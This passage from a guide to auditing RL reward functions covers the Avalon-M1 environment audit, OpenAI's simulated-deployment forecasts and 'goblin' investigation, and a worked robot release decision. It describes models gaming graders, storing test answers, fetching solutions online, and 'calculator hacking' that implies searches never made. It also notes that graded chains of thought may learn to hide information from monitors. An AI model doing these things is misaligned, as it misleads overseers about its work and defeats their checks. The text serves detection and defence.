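If a program or another model labels the failures, a person should label a random sample without seeing the automated labels. Small labeling errors can greatly distort the measured rate of rare failures. Suppose a grader catches every serious failure but also flags 2% of harmless rollouts. A true failure rate of 1% would then be measured as about 3%, and a true rate of 4% as about 5.9%, so a fourfold increase would look like a doubling.

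### Which rollouts to read

A random sample of rollouts shows what the policy usually does. If a fault occurs in 5% of rollouts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it. The highest-scoring rollouts are also worth reading because exploiting a loophole in the reward often scores higher than doing the task as intended.

Rollouts that are too similar are easy to overlook, because each one may look acceptable by itself. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small language model to write social media posts about news articles. Early in training, the eight posts in a batch earned varied rewards, from 0.21 to 0.48 in one example. By steps 80 to 100, the rewards ranged only from 0.35 to 0.38, and after step 100 all eight posts were identical, each consisting of a headline and a link.

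Krishnan and Evans say the model learned that identical posts were safe because they produce no gradient. It seems more likely that the model drifted toward posts that avoided penalties and then got stuck, because when all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. The penalties could total 0.85, while positive rewards were usually between 0.1 and 0.8. When Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for similar posts, the model began repeating phrases within a single post. They later cut the penalties by 60–75% but report no controlled test of that change. Logging the spread of rewards and the similarity of responses in each batch would automatically flag this kind of collapse.

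### How Avalon-M1's developers audited 147 environments

Zarov and colleagues audited their training environments throughout the run, because a stronger policy kept finding faults that earlier reviews had missed. Every one to three days, they extracted a record of each session, with every tool result (its text, reward and metadata), every error, and the reason the session ended. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They ran four kinds of check:

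- *Invariants* are conditions that should always hold. A session should not end twice, receive credit after it has ended, or earn an infinite reward.
- *Health rates* measure how many sessions crashed.
- *Signatures* are patterns in the agents' actions and the tools' outputs that suggest a shortcut, such as reading the grader's files or receiving text that resembles the answer.
- *Score patterns* include many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns credit.

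As part of the score check, the researchers took the three best sessions in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from its edit history, and examined what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

This rebuilding exposed undeserved scores. In one environment, agents had to write a graphics driver, but 93% of the visible tests for one function expected it to fail. The top three scores were between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each came from making that function always fail. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another environment, 53 of 225 sessions had exactly the same score, which a program could earn by reporting an error for every input.

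The team merged 305 repairs across 114 environment repositories. The table lists some of the faults. An environment can appear in several rows.

| Fault | Repair | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages contained the answer or hidden test names | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Crashes and system limits ended sessions | Set explicit limits and recover from failures | 49 |
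| Tasks were broken or graded incorrectly | Correct or remove them | 34 |
| Constant answers earned much of the score | Subtract what guessing earns | 16 |
| Agents passed off existing software as work done from scratch | Check the source and how it was built | 15 |
| Agents could find the solution in files, project history or online | Restrict access and add the tests only at grading | 14 |
| Reward rose with the number of tool calls, or passive play earned as much as active play | Pay only at the end and compare with passive play | 11 |
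| Programs contained stored answers to public tests | Alter the tests or generate new ones | 2 |

Suppose a program has to accept valid items and reject invalid ones. Let a be the share of valid items it accepts and b the share of invalid items it rejects. One environment multiplied the two shares, which gives a score of zero if the program always gives the same answer but still rewards random guessing. Youden's J, a + b − 1, corrects for this because its expected value is zero under random guessing.

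| Strategy | a | b | a × b | a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In that environment, a simulated coin-flipper would have scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. Any team can run this test before training by scoring a few trivial policies, such as one that does nothing or one that always gives the same answer.

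Crashes can also distort the reward. If a grader times out on long answers and returns zero, the policy learns to write short ones. Zarov and colleagues therefore treat a false zero as a reward fault, while a session that the system marks as lost can be dropped or repeated. Their protections also caused problems. In 23 environments, they had to repair cases where a safeguard blocked honest work or the grader hid its results.

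These figures come from the team that ran the training. They count the faults the team repaired but not those that remained, and there was no matching run without the repairs. Loopholes may also affect a model's behavior outside the environment where it learns them. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reward hacks learned in production coding environments led to wider misbehavior, including sabotage.

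### Changing the conditions

A policy can pass every familiar test by relying on something that happens to be true in all of them. Suppose a delivery robot has trained only on streets where the right address is at the last house. It may have learned to read addresses or to drive to the end of the street. Testing it with the right address in the middle of the street would show which it learned, while changing the color of the houses would not.

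In one of the Avalon-M1 environments, agents had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. The environment altered its test programs to catch stored answers, but it changed only names and spacing. One submission had stored answers in a form that ignored both, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate compiler. When the developers also changed the structure of the programs, the stored answers failed on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues consider testing on newly generated programs the complete fix.

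It often helps to test a language model in cases where competing explanations of its behavior predict different actions. In July 2026, OpenAI described tests of whether a model tries to please its grader. If researchers lead the model to believe that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the model adopts it, that might be evidence of pleasing the grader. But the model might instead have inferred that the user wants the same style, or the training might only have made the style more prominent. OpenAI therefore made the grader's preference conflict with the user's or the developer's, so the model had to choose between them.

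### Comparing with the last accepted policy

A new policy's failure rate is easier to interpret when compared with that of the policy it would replace. The comparison should use the same tasks, graders, time limits and tools for both. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a version of this comparison at OpenAI. They take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehavior, and fixed graders count the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers check these forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic.

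A model that can recognize a test may behave differently in it, so it helps that the simulated conversations rarely look like tests. A detector classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the rollouts from each standard evaluation.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

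The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, not to changes in what users ask. Simulation can also miss rare failures, since a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

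### Tracing a verbal habit to one reward

When an audit finds an unwanted behavior, the team can compare how each reward term scores rollouts that show the behavior and rollouts that don't. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation and goes further than the company's account of the GPT-4o update, which did not isolate a cause.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. After GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. A personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that setting.

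OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures. This comparison is much better than comparing averages over all answers because it holds the task fixed. It does not show whether the reward favored the creatures themselves or a playful style that often included them. Editing the creature out of an answer and scoring both versions would distinguish the two explanations.

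The reward applied only when the Nerdy setting was on, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when the setting was off. OpenAI attributes this increase to transfer between the two conditions, perhaps helped by reusing model-written answers as training examples. It found many answers that mentioned these creatures in the training data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often because users could no longer select the personality; OpenAI had not retrained the model. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI added an instruction to discourage this in Codex, its coding tool. The evidence links the mentions to the reward signal but does not show that removing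 the signal stops them. Training a later model without the signal but on unfiltered data would test that.

In another case, OpenAI knew about the reward fault before it looked for the effects. The company had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide information that a monitor needs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. The outside reviewer largely agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models.

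### A release decision

Suppose a team has a new policy for its delivery robot. The reward is 10 for a delivery, −10 for a collision with a person, and 0 for any other failure. The team runs the new policy and the last accepted one on 500 trips each.

| Result | Last accepted policy | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Deliveries | 400 (80%) | 440 (88%) |
| Harmless failures | 95 (19%) | 40 (8%) |
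| Collisions | 5 (1%) | 20 (4%) |

The candidate should not be released, even though reward and success have both risen. Over 10,000 trips, it would make about 800 more deliveries and hit about 300 more people. It earns more reward because the collision penalty is below 10 × 0.08 / 0.03, or about 27, the value at which the two policies would earn the same. A collision limit written down before the test would prevent extra deliveries from outweighing extra collisions.

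The number of trips matters because collisions are rare. Verma gives a standard formula for how many training seeds a comparison needs, and a version for failure rates gives the number of rollouts per policy:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a rise from 1% to 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 420 rollouts per policy. An exact test is safer with so few failures and needs about 490, so 500 is a sensible choice. The formula gives these figures for other changes.

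| Change in failure rate | Rollouts per policy |
|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 97 |
| 1% to 4% | 420 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4,300 |

With 100 trips per policy, the candidate would have about a 12% chance of colliding no more often than the old policy. If the team already knows the old policy's collision rate precisely from long use, it needs only about 200 trips with the candidate.

In the example, the collision rate rose by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 4.9. An interval that included zero would not have shown that the candidate was safe. Even 300 trips without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%.

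The formula assumes independent rollouts. Repeating 21 routes 20 times each gives 420 trips, but trips on the same route tend to succeed or fail together. If outcomes on the same route have a correlation of 0.2, those trips provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. The team should use as many different routes as it can.

Comparing two trained policies is enough for the release decision, because the team would release the candidate policy itself. To show that a new reward term caused the extra collisions, the team would still need to train with several seeds, both with and without the term.

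### A record for each reward term

A reward record lists what the team has learned about each term, so anyone who changes the reward later doesn't have to rediscover it. The table shows two possible entries for the robot after the failed release. The robot's reward now includes a speed term, which averages about zero in the trips above.

| Field | Speed term | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shaping, to get an untrained robot moving | Task objective |
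| Code version | Reward 3.2 | Reward 3.2 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 10 |
| Range before weighting | −1 to 1 per trip | −1 to 0, once per trip |
| Tests | Correct on known cases; failed the loop test | Correct on known cases, including contact from behind |
| Known interactions | Suspected with the delivery reward; not yet tested with separate seeds | None measured |
| Unresolved faults | Pays for speed near people | Sensor misses light contact |

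A term's range belongs beside its weight because neither alone shows the term's size. Each test result should also include the learning algorithm, starting model and number of seeds. An entry of "none measured" is clearer than a blank, which could mean either that the team found no interaction or that it never looked for one.

Verma also records the version of the parser, the code that extracts an answer from a response. Changing the parser can change the reward even when the formula stays the same. The team can run a new parser on the full responses saved from old rollouts and see which scores change.

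### When to audit again

The audit applies to one policy under certain conditions, so the team has to decide what to repeat when either changes.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training, or a new seed | The whole audit |
| New term, weight, normalization or learning algorithm | Checks and interaction tests for the affected terms, then the whole audit of the new policy |
| New reward code or parser, with no retraining | Scores on saved rollouts |
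| New tools, users or standing instructions for the same policy | Failure counts and changed-condition tests in the new setting |
| Training data written by an earlier policy | A search of the data for known faults, then the whole audit |
| A repaired loophole | The search for shortcuts, then the whole audit after retraining |

After developers close one loophole, a policy can exploit another. In one Avalon-M1 environment, the developers removed later versions of a software project from its history because they contained the solutions. A later audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions, the policy had fetched the project or its solution from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. If the developers had checked only the history, they would have concluded that the fix had worked.
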